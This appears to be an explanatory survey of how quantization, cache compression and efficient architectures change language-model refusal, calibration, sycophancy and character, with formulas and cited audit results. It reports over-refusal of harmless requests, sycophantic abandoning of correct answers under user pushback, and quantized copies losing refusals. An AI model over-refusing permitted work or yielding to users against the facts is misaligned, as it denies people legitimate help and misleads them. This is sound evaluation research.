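# How cost-saving inference designs affect the behaviour and character of language models

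## How models are made cheaper to run, and what counts as a change in behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and every piece costs its operator money. Developers reduce this cost in many ways, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely, shrinking the memory it keeps of earlier text, or building it so that only part of the network is active at any moment. They usually check that the cheaper model scores about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. These tests do not measure whether it still declines the same requests, whether its confidence still matches how often it is right, whether it gives in more easily when a user objects, or whether it still has the same manner and values.

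### What happens when a model runs

A model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its network consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The network passes the text through a stack of layers, then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

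Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token the layer computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. In a survey of efficient designs, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Speed Always Wins*, define the output for token $t$ in a way that amounts to

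$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j}}$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values. The shares $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. A layer normally does this many times in parallel, and each of the parallel units is an attention head.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, using example conversations and rewards for preferred replies, until the network answers like an assistant. Much of what users would call the model's behaviour comes from this later stage, including refusing dangerous requests. The same weights encode both this behaviour and the model's knowledge of subjects such as grammar and chemistry, so changing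 them to cut costs could in principle disturb either.

Running a model has two phases that strain the hardware differently, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed is often the limit. In decode, it writes the reply token by token, and memory is the limit. The chip has to fetch weights from memory for each new token, and according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), it performs only about two arithmetic operations per byte fetched. Most of its arithmetic units sit idle in the meantime.

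Dividing the number of bytes to fetch by the speed of the memory gives a rough estimate of the time per token. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. With 4-bit weights, the minimum falls to 1.2 milliseconds. Real savings tend to be smaller. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of about this size answering one user at a time, with 16-bit weights, and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory speed, while the much slower L4 reached 81%.

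Operators can also answer many users in one batch, fetching the weights once for all of them. But each conversation needs its own record of earlier text, and these records must fit in memory too.

### Four ways to save

Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits. The full-precision original of a model has weights in 16-bit numbers, and a quantized copy replaces each weight with one of a few permitted levels. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels. Suppose these run from −0.8 to 0.7. The step between neighbours is then 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The difference of −0.04 is the rounding error. This simplest method goes by the name of round-to-nearest, and with a step size $s$ it amounts to

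$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \quad -8 \le q \le 7, \quad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

where $w$ is the original weight and $\hat{w}$ the quantized one. The file holds only the whole number $q$ (here 3) and one value of $s$ for a whole group of weights. *MobileMoE* (2026), which describes a family of models for phones, uses exactly this range with groups of 32. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) uses −7 to 7, packs two weights into each byte, and describes 4-bit weights as standard in deployment.

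When weights share a step size, one large weight can make the rounding coarser for the whole group. If one weight is 7.0, the step must grow to 1.0 for the levels to reach it, and 0.34 now rounds to 0. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights but take more memory. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) mainly tested a format that takes 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32, including the extra numbers stored for each group. More elaborate methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model before choosing the levels. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore have quite different rounding errors.

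To generate each new token, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software stores these vectors in the key-value cache and rereads them for every new token instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the text and dominates memory use in long conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) studies storing the vectors in a few bits each, sometimes as few as two per number. This leaves the weights unchanged but introduces rounding error into attention, which now compares each query with slightly wrong keys. Other methods discard the entries of some tokens altogether.

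A developer can also design the model to store less. In ordinary attention, each head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set, and in multi-head latent attention, the model stores one short compressed vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further than most. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers share keys and values and whose cache holds them in 4 bits. The part of the cache that covers the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, roughly 1/437 as much as in the company's first model, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte.

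A mixture of experts saves computation because a router sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token. It must still keep all its weights in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Ma and Patterson therefore count the design among the trends that make models harder to run, although it helps with training.

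### Changes to a finished model and designs fixed before training

How researchers can measure a cost-saving method's effect on behaviour depends mainly on when the method is applied. Anyone who has the weights can quantize them or compress the cache after training, and the original model still exists for comparison. A researcher can give both versions the same prompts under the same settings, and any difference between the replies comes from either the change or chance.

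Researchers can rarely compare the same model with and without grouped-query attention, latent attention or mixture of experts. The developer chooses these designs before training starts, and the resulting weights work only with the chosen design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has no version that uses ordinary attention and has no router. Making one would require training it on the same 33 trillion tokens and repeating the post-training, which nobody is likely to pay for at that size, though training pairs of small models is more feasible.

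Comparing two related models does not settle much about how a cost-saving design affects behaviour. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash outperforms the earlier V4-Flash with about a quarter of the cache. But the newer model also has 552 billion weights in its main network, up from 284 billion, and was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens, up from 32 trillion, then post-trained on new data. If it also turned out to refuse more or flatter less, the smaller cache would be only one of several possible causes.

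The two kinds of saving overlap somewhat. Developers increasingly use quantization-aware training, which lets the weights adapt to rounding while they are still changing. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI used this method on Kimi K2 Thinking and released the model's experts in 4-bit form. When a developer releases only the 4-bit weights, outsiders have no full-precision original to test. Even a developer that has the original may not be able to isolate the effect of rounding. The MobileMoE team, for example, began quantization-aware training with a 16-bit model that had already learned to follow instructions, then trained it on about 21 billion more tokens, so a comparison of the two versions mixes the effect of rounding with the effect of extra training.

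Some cost-saving methods modify an existing model, which leaves an original to compare with. Sun and colleagues describe linearization, which converts a trained standard model to a form of attention that needs less computation. The engineering behind *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* included deleting half of an existing model's experts, from 256 per layer to 128.

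### Measuring refusal and over-refusal

Refusal means declining a harmful request, and over-refusal means declining a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Xu and colleagues say the reason to test refusal separately is that it "is a behavior, not a likelihood". A quantized copy can predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original and still comply with a request that the original declined.

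Studies usually test a model on a fixed list of prompts. XSTest, which many studies use, has 250 harmless prompts that sound risky and 200 unsafe ones. A second language model normally labels each reply. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) counts a polite explanation that steers the user elsewhere as a refusal, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals. Kaya's judge labels each reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for. These choices change the measured rates a good deal. In one set of replies from a small model, Kaya's automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1%, while Kaya read the same replies and found it in 38.3%, largely because many replies hit a length limit just as the model began to comply. Rates from different judges are therefore hard to compare, though a before-and-after comparison with one judge can still be informative.

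A refusal rate on harmful prompts also means little without the rate on harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two with a tool from the psychology of perception. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve. In the standard definitions,

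$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and a lower $c$ means more refusing overall. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while a cheaper version refuses 98% and 30%. $d'$ is about 2.6 for both, but $c$ falls from 0 to about −0.8, so the cheaper version refuses more often without being any better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A test that used only harmful requests would make it look safer.

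Older lists have also become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in a newer set, FalseReject. The paper also shows that some apparent refusals may not come from the model. On one set of harmless prompts, a separate filter run by the provider blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A test of compression run through such a service would partly measure the filter.

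### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Researchers can ask the model to state a number, or read off the probability that the network gives to its answer, and the two need not agree. The common summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

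$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. Say a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. The gap is 10 points in one bin and zero in the other, so the error is 0.05.

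Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. If compression makes a model err more often without changing the confidence it states, its calibration gets worse.

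*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for every answer gets a near-perfect score on expected calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Careful studies add a measure such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always states 70% has an AUROC of one half, the same as guessing.

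### Measuring sycophancy and character

Sycophancy is changing an answer to agree with what the user believes or wants. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it with three tests, and a model's result on one can change without the others changing. The first counts how often a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. In the second, the user describes their background and beliefs, and the test counts how often the model takes their side on a matter of opinion. The third tests for social flattery, with a judge looking for replies that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct advice or accept a premise they should have questioned.

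The results of sycophancy tests depend heavily on wording. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which challenges such as "Are you sure?" made chat models give up a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises existing tests for each using a single fixed script. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also argues that a model changes its answer when the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held the answer, and that a simple rate of changed answers mixes the two. This is a more serious problem than wording when comparing versions of a model. If rounding error makes a model slightly less sure of the right answer from the start, it will change its answer more often and look more sycophantic, even though it gives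 the user's opinion no more weight than before.

Character is the hardest of these to define. It is the traits, values and manner that a model shows consistently across situations, and developers shape it deliberately in post-training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, asked differently trained versions of one model where to buy steroids. A refusal test would score them all the same because they all declined, but one did so with gentle concern, one with sarcasm, and one with a line about rivers carving stone.

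A model's descriptions of itself agree only weakly with how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues look at its choices instead. They give the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and tell it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answers an ordinary user's message, and a judge model identifies which trait it chose. From 25,000 such replies, they rank the traits by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. They built the method to compare a model before and after character training, but it would work as well for comparing a quantized copy with its original.

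### Shift and churn

With two versions and one set of prompts, there are two different things to count. The shift is the net change in the rate of a behaviour. Churn is the share of prompts on which the versions behave differently, in either direction. If $a$ of $N$ prompts change from refusing to complying and $b$ change the other way, then

$$\text{shift in compliance} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{a+b}{N}$$

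Suppose a model and its cheaper copy answer the same 1,000 prompts. The copy complies with 100 that the original refused and refuses 100 that the original complied with. Churn, the share of prompts on which behaviour changed, is 20%, but the shift in the compliance rate is zero. If the copy instead complied with 150 that the original refused and refused 50 that it complied with, churn would still be 20%, but the compliance rate would rise by 10 percentage points.

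The idea of flips predates its use for refusal. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) noticed that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy had often changed right answers to wrong and wrong answers to right in similar numbers, and they called these changes flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that a benchmark score hides so much because it combines how far compression moves the model's probabilities, how many token choices change as a result, and how many of those changes reach the final answer.

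Some churn appears even when compression barely changes a model. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models, and the copies predicted ordinary text practically as well as the originals. Kaya then gave the models harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant reply for them to continue. The judge's label differed between original and copy on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, while the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. Rerunning two of the originals on 100 prompts gave identical text every time, which rules out random variation in the software as the cause. Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies are near the border between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance can change an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply.

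This also affects how to read a measure that appears in several studies of compression, the share of the original's refusals that the cheaper version loses. Xu and colleagues define it as

$$\text{refusals lost} = \frac{\text{prompts the original refuses and the copy answers}}{\text{prompts the original refuses}}$$

This measure counts changes in only one direction. If the original in the example above had refused 500 of the 1,000 prompts, the copy would have lost 20% of those refusals while refusing just as often overall. The shift is the relevant number for an operator who wants to know how often a service will comply with harmful requests. Churn matters to a developer who checked particular dangerous prompts on the original and is relying on the copy to refuse the same ones.

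## Four views of what cheaper inference does to behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much cost-saving methods change a model's behaviour. Some hold that a well-made copy is equivalent to its original in practice. Others think alignment, meaning the behaviour that post-training instils, such as refusal, breaks sooner than capability does. A third group thinks each quantized copy's behaviour shifts in its own way. These three views concern changes to a finished model. The fourth concerns designs that developers choose before training, and its holders argue that training sets a model's behaviour and architecture matters little.

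### A well-made copy is equivalent in practice

Chat models rarely give the same answer twice, because the software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) point out that most open models come with recommended settings for this random choice, and that even an unquantized model's results vary by about 1% from run to run under these settings. They argue that a quantized copy whose results stay within that range is lossless for practical purposes.

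Helcig and colleagues set two standards. To meet the looser one, a copy's benchmark accuracy has to stay within the run-to-run variation, and their method managed this with as few as 3.3 bits per weight. The stricter one compares the probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$ that the original and the copy give to each possible next token $k$. The overlap between them is

$$\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

If the original gives two tokens 70% and 30%, and the copy gives them 65% and 35%, the overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each token, 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95. To meet the standard, the overlap must average at least 0.99 over many positions in sample text, which took 5 to 6 bits per weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, quantization levels fitted to the range of the weights met the standard at 5.5 bits, while levels centred on zero needed 7.0.

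The best argument for this view rests on the stricter standard, which covers behaviours that nobody thought to test. Everything a chat model does comes out as tokens, so a copy with the same token probabilities would also refuse, flatter and joke at the same rates. Suppose the overlap is at least 0.99 at every token, and the first five tokens determine whether a reply is a refusal. The two refusal rates can then differ by at most about 5 percentage points. But Helcig and colleagues use an average, which guarantees less. If 49 positions out of 50 matched perfectly and the other had an overlap of 0.5, the average would still be 0.99, and that one position could be where the model starts to refuse or comply.

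*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) provides the broadest benchmark evidence for this view. The researchers quantized 12 chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and tested them on 13 datasets. They used four methods. AWQ and GPTQ mostly stored the weights in 4 bits, while SmoothQuant and FP8 used 8 bits for both the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes. FP8 is a floating-point format, so its levels are closer together near zero than at large values. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Where the researchers tried two versions of GPTQ, it gives the lower score.

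| Model | 16-bit original | FP8 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.8 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.5 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.8 |

The FP8 copies stayed within 0.4 points of the original at every size, and the 4-bit copies did too at 70 billion weights. The smallest model performed much worse at 4 bits. With GPTQ, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 33.4 to 8.0.

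Many operators also lack the memory to run the original model, so they must choose between a quantized large model and an unquantized small one. A 4-bit Llama-2-13B takes 6.5 gigabytes and beat the 14-gigabyte 16-bit Llama-2-7B on most tests. It lost on TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Lee and colleagues take these losses as a sign that quantization can compromise alignment, but the larger model already trailed on TruthfulQA before quantization, at 44.0 against 45.3. Only the IFEval result reversed after quantization, with the 13B model falling from 37.5 to about 33 against the smaller model's 35.3.

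The same evaluation shows that a good average can hide a poor result on one test. The AWQ copy of the 405B model has one of the two best average scores in the table, yet it scored only 47.5 on IFEval, while the FP8 copy of the same model scored 72.4. The AWQ copy of the 70B model lost almost nothing on that test, so the problem may be with the 405B copy rather than with AWQ.

Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in conversation. Quantized copies did worse on coding and science but gained about a point on reasoning. The researchers read the replies and found that the copies often answered reasoning questions more concisely, which GPT-4 scored higher, and that GPT-4 had marked a wrong answer as correct. So a change in manner caused by quantization could show up as an improvement. None of the 13 datasets measured refusal or sycophancy.

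Singh and Sajjad (2025) offer some support for this view in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They found no drastic change in calibration or the activity of individual neurons in models quantized to 4 and 8 bits, though the effects varied by model and task.

### Alignment is more fragile than capability

Quantization software usually tries to keep a layer's output close to what it was. With weights $W$, inputs $X$ and a rounding function $Q$, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the error to be minimised as

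$$E = \lVert WX - Q(W)\,Q(X) \rVert^2$$

This formula doesn't account for how an error affects behaviour, so an error that slightly changes the choice between two synonyms counts as much as one of the same size that turns a refusal into compliance. The sample inputs don't correct for this either. Wee and colleagues tuned the methods they compared on 128 passages of Wikipedia text, and encyclopaedia articles contain few requests that a model should decline.

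Developers often then check the copy by its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts $N$ tokens, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i)\Bigr)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Refusals make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could lose many of them without much effect on this average.

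That explains how damage to refusal could go unnoticed, but not why refusal should be damaged more than other abilities. Xu and colleagues propose a geometric reason. Earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in a model's internal state, which has thousands of dimensions. Suppose rounding adds noise equal to 0.1% of the signal's average strength. If the signal along the refusal directions is only a hundredth as strong as the average, the same noise amounts to 10% there. Xu and colleagues suggest that such weak signals would explain their results. In their most striking example, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on one test when they stored its cache in 4 bits, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

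Wee and colleagues give a reason to expect rounding to push a chat model back towards the pre-trained model it came from, which never learned to refuse. The two models give nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, and the effect of safety training is concentrated in the few places where they differ. If rounding blurs those differences, it should weaken that effect. In their tests, post-training had raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of safety questions from 50.3% to 62.6%, and one method that stored both weights and activations in 4 bits lowered it to 51.6%. However, the same 4-bit copy also lost nearly 6 points on general benchmarks, and answering questions about safety is different from refusing dangerous requests.

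"More fragile" is also hard to interpret here, because a 3% rise in perplexity and a 15.2% loss of refusals have no common scale, and the second figure includes changes in only one direction. The argument would be stronger if it compared refusal with another specific behaviour, such as solving a particular type of mathematics problem, measured in the same way. Small models can lose that kind of ability too, as the GSM8K result shows.

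### Each copy shifts in its own way

Quantizing a model adds one particular rounding error to its weights, and countless other errors have exactly the same size. Let $R(W)$ be the probability that a model with weights $W$ refuses, averaged over a set of requests. For a small error $E$,

$$R(W + E) \approx R(W) + g \cdot E$$

where $g$ describes how refusal responds to a small change in each weight. Reversing every sign in $E$ gives an error of the same size that moves refusal by the same amount the other way. So the size of the error cannot determine whether a copy refuses more or less. If the errors have no systematic relation to $g$, shifts across many copies should average out near zero, while any single copy may still shift substantially.

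In Kaya's tests of small chat models, one 4-bit copy became more compliant under one test, and a copy of another model became less compliant under a different test. Random errors of the same size had little effect on average. On this view, an operator can't predict what a copy will do from the number of bits or the name of the method. This would also explain why published tests contradict each other, since Kaya writes that "audits of different builds can disagree even about the same model".

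*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides evidence from more models and methods. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, from six models, and correlates measures of text quality with measures of safety. All 36 pairs of measures had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated and each model's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six correlations for a given pair would have the same sign only about 3% of the time. The mixed signs are therefore evidence against a strong relationship that holds across models, but they do not show that the models respond in opposite ways.

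The approximation above holds only while the error is small. Post-training has set the weights so that refusal works well, and a large enough change in almost any direction could damage it. Copies might therefore shift unpredictably at 4 bits and mostly get worse at 2. Xu and colleagues report that storing the cache in 2 bits made models refuse more harmless requests and comply with more harmful ones, which looks more like a reduced ability to tell the two apart than a general shift toward refusing or complying.

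### Training sets behaviour, and architecture matters little

Grouped-query attention and mixture of experts also restrict what a network can do, but the weights adapt to the restriction during training. If sharing keys between heads makes some distinction harder to represent, the network can learn to represent it elsewhere, and post-training teaches refusal to the same network that people will use. Rounding a finished model's weights happens after training, so the network cannot adjust to it in this way.

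An OpenAI employee writing as jbetker (2023) made the boldest version of the case in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After training many generative models, jbetker concluded that sufficiently large models trained on the same data for long enough end up behaving the same way, and that only the dataset determines their behaviour. The post describes personal experience, illustrated mostly with image generators, and gives no measurements.

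Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models on the same text in the same order. Six were transformers, the standard attention-based design, six were Mamba models and six were RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of using ordinary attention. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities that the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. Mamba differs from a transformer far more than grouped-query attention differs from ordinary attention, so we might expect grouped-query attention to have an even smaller effect.

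These models had at most 169 million weights and no post-training, so they had no refusal behaviour or assistant character to compare. A correlation over ordinary words is also an average, much like perplexity. If Xu and colleagues are right that such averages hide changes in refusal, two architectures could correlate this closely and still refuse differently after the same post-training.

The case therefore also depends on evidence about post-training. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that in several families of open models, a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones is small or near zero in the pre-trained models and emerges in post-training. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two unintended effects of post-training. Changes in April 2025 made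 ChatGPT more sycophantic and led to a rollback, and in April 2026 two processes combined to give GPT models an obsession with goblins. These cases show that post-training alone can change a model's character, but they don't rule out an effect from architecture, which CSET also lists as an influence.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument specifically about safety. After comparing 32 open models, the team at Huawei concluded that reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more than size and architecture. Some of the models share the same base and design but differ a good deal in safety because of their post-training.

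### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

The last view is compatible with any of the others. If refusal is learned in training and stored in the weights, changing the weights afterwards is an obvious way to damage it. A developer could reasonably expect a mixture of experts to refuse as reliably as an ordinary network with the same training, and still distrust a 4-bit copy of either. The views about finished models are also partly compatible with each other. Kaya, who found shifts in 4-bit copies, recommends 8 bits where memory allows, and Xu and colleagues object to perplexity as a test but don't dispute that a close enough copy behaves like the original.

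The views conflict over copies that score well but are not that close to the original, including many 4-bit ones. One issue is whether more answers change than noise would explain. The run-to-run variation that Helcig and colleagues describe is a fair standard for judging churn in individual answers. It is a poor standard for judging a shift in the refusal rate, because random sampling does not change that rate over enough prompts and runs.

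Another question is whether the shifts have a common direction. If alignment is generally more fragile, copies made with many methods from many models should tend to comply with harmful requests more often than the originals. If each rounding error has its own effect, some copies should comply more often and others less. Even if the average shift is near zero, an operator's single copy could still comply more often.

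Quality checks may miss a shift in behaviour. In ten of the 45 quantized copies that Kadadekar tested, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality held roughly steady or improved. The largest fall was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B. But Kadadekar's quality measures mostly compared the wording of replies with reference texts. Lee and colleagues' own GPTQ copy of the same model did very badly at mathematics, so a capability benchmark might have caught the problem. It would have been less useful for Llama-3.2-3B, where the refusal rate of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies fell by 21 to 23 points, while Lee and colleagues' 4-bit copies lost less than 2 points on average across the six benchmarks.

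The hardest of these disagreements to settle is whether architecture affects behaviour independently of training, because few released models differ only in architecture. The three safest models that Li and colleagues tested all use a mixture of experts, but the team writes that the architecture's effect on safety "remains unclear", because each developer trains for safety differently.

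## Refusal in models with quantized weights

Audits of quantized models have reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every quantization method they tested made models less safe. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that for seven of nine models, attempts to extract harmful replies succeeded no more often on the 4-bit copy than on the original. Kaya found shifts in both directions. The audits used different models, prompts and ways of recognising a refusal. They also cover quantization methods that choose the rounded values in quite different ways.

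### How each method chooses its rounded values

Round-to-nearest treats every weight the same, whatever it does in the model. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) first runs sample text through the model to see which inputs to a layer tend to be large, because an error in a weight matters more when a large input multiplies it. It scales those weights up by a factor $\alpha$ before rounding and back down afterwards:

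$$\hat{w} = \frac{Q(\alpha w)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart. Plain rounding turns 0.34 into 0.3, an error of 0.04. With $\alpha = 2$, AWQ doubles 0.34 to 0.68, rounds it to 0.7 and halves it to 0.35, an error of 0.01. But scaling up some weights can widen the gap between levels for their whole group, which makes rounding less accurate for the other weights.

GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. For example, if two weights, 0.34 and 0.33, always receive equal inputs, only their sum of 0.67 matters. Round-to-nearest makes both 0.3, for a sum of 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.4, for a sum of 0.7, which is closer to 0.67. In a real layer, GPTQ uses sample text to estimate how the inputs vary together.

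GGUF is the llama.cpp project's file format, and it can hold weights at many precisions. According to the *GGUF quantization guide*, it is the default for people who run models on their own computers. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the digit is the nominal number of bits per weight, K marks a family of formats that divide the weights into blocks, each with its own step size, and M stands for a medium-sized mix that gives some parts of the model more bits than others. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from a project that tests models mostly on consumer hardware, puts Q4_K_M at about 4.85 bits per weight, and AWQ and GPTQ at about 4.

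### The largest reported losses

Kadadekar compared six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2 and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Each version answered 735 quality prompts, on tasks such as summarisation and coding, and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts included 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

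The audit looks for copies that a quality check would wrongly approve. Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 percentage points while its quality score improves or drops by no more than 2 points. Nine of the 45 copies met this definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. A 2-bit copy of Mistral-7B narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. In contrast, according to a judge model, none of the 4-bit (Q4_K_M) or 5-bit (Q5_K_M) GGUF copies changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points in either direction.

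The 68-point loss comes from a program that searches each reply for about 15 typical refusal phrases, not from that judge. By the judge's labels, the largest change in any copy was 57 points. The table gives both measures for eight of the ten copies that Kadadekar flagged. The rates are from the technical report, which covers the same models and formats. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text.

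| Copy | Refusal by keywords, % | Refusal by judge, % | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 93.6 → 25.5 | 100 → 55.7 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 93.6 → 31.8 | 100 → 62.6 | +8.3 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6 → 3.2 | 70.0 → 41.9 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 76.4 → 53.6 | 100 → 77.3 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 76.4 → 55.5 | 100 → 78.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | 93.6 → 80.0 | 100 → 96.4 | +1.0 |
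| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 93.2 → 80.9 | 99.8 → 96.1 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | 23.6 → 12.3 | 91.3 → 82.9 | −2.1 |

The two measures differ because a keyword search misses refusals phrased in unexpected words. Mistral-7B often declines with phrases such as "I'd rather not discuss", so the search found refusals in only 23.6% of its replies before any heavy compression, while the judge found them in 91.3%. Quantization can also change the wording. The most common opening of Llama-3.2-1B's refusals changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that" in the GPTQ copy. If the new phrase is not on the keyword list, the search counts a refusal as compliance. An extreme case is the 2-bit GGUF copy of the same model, whose refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8% by keywords but only from 100% to 97.7% by the judge. The judge can err in the other direction, because very low precision often garbles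 a model's text and a judge may mistake a garbled reply for a refusal.

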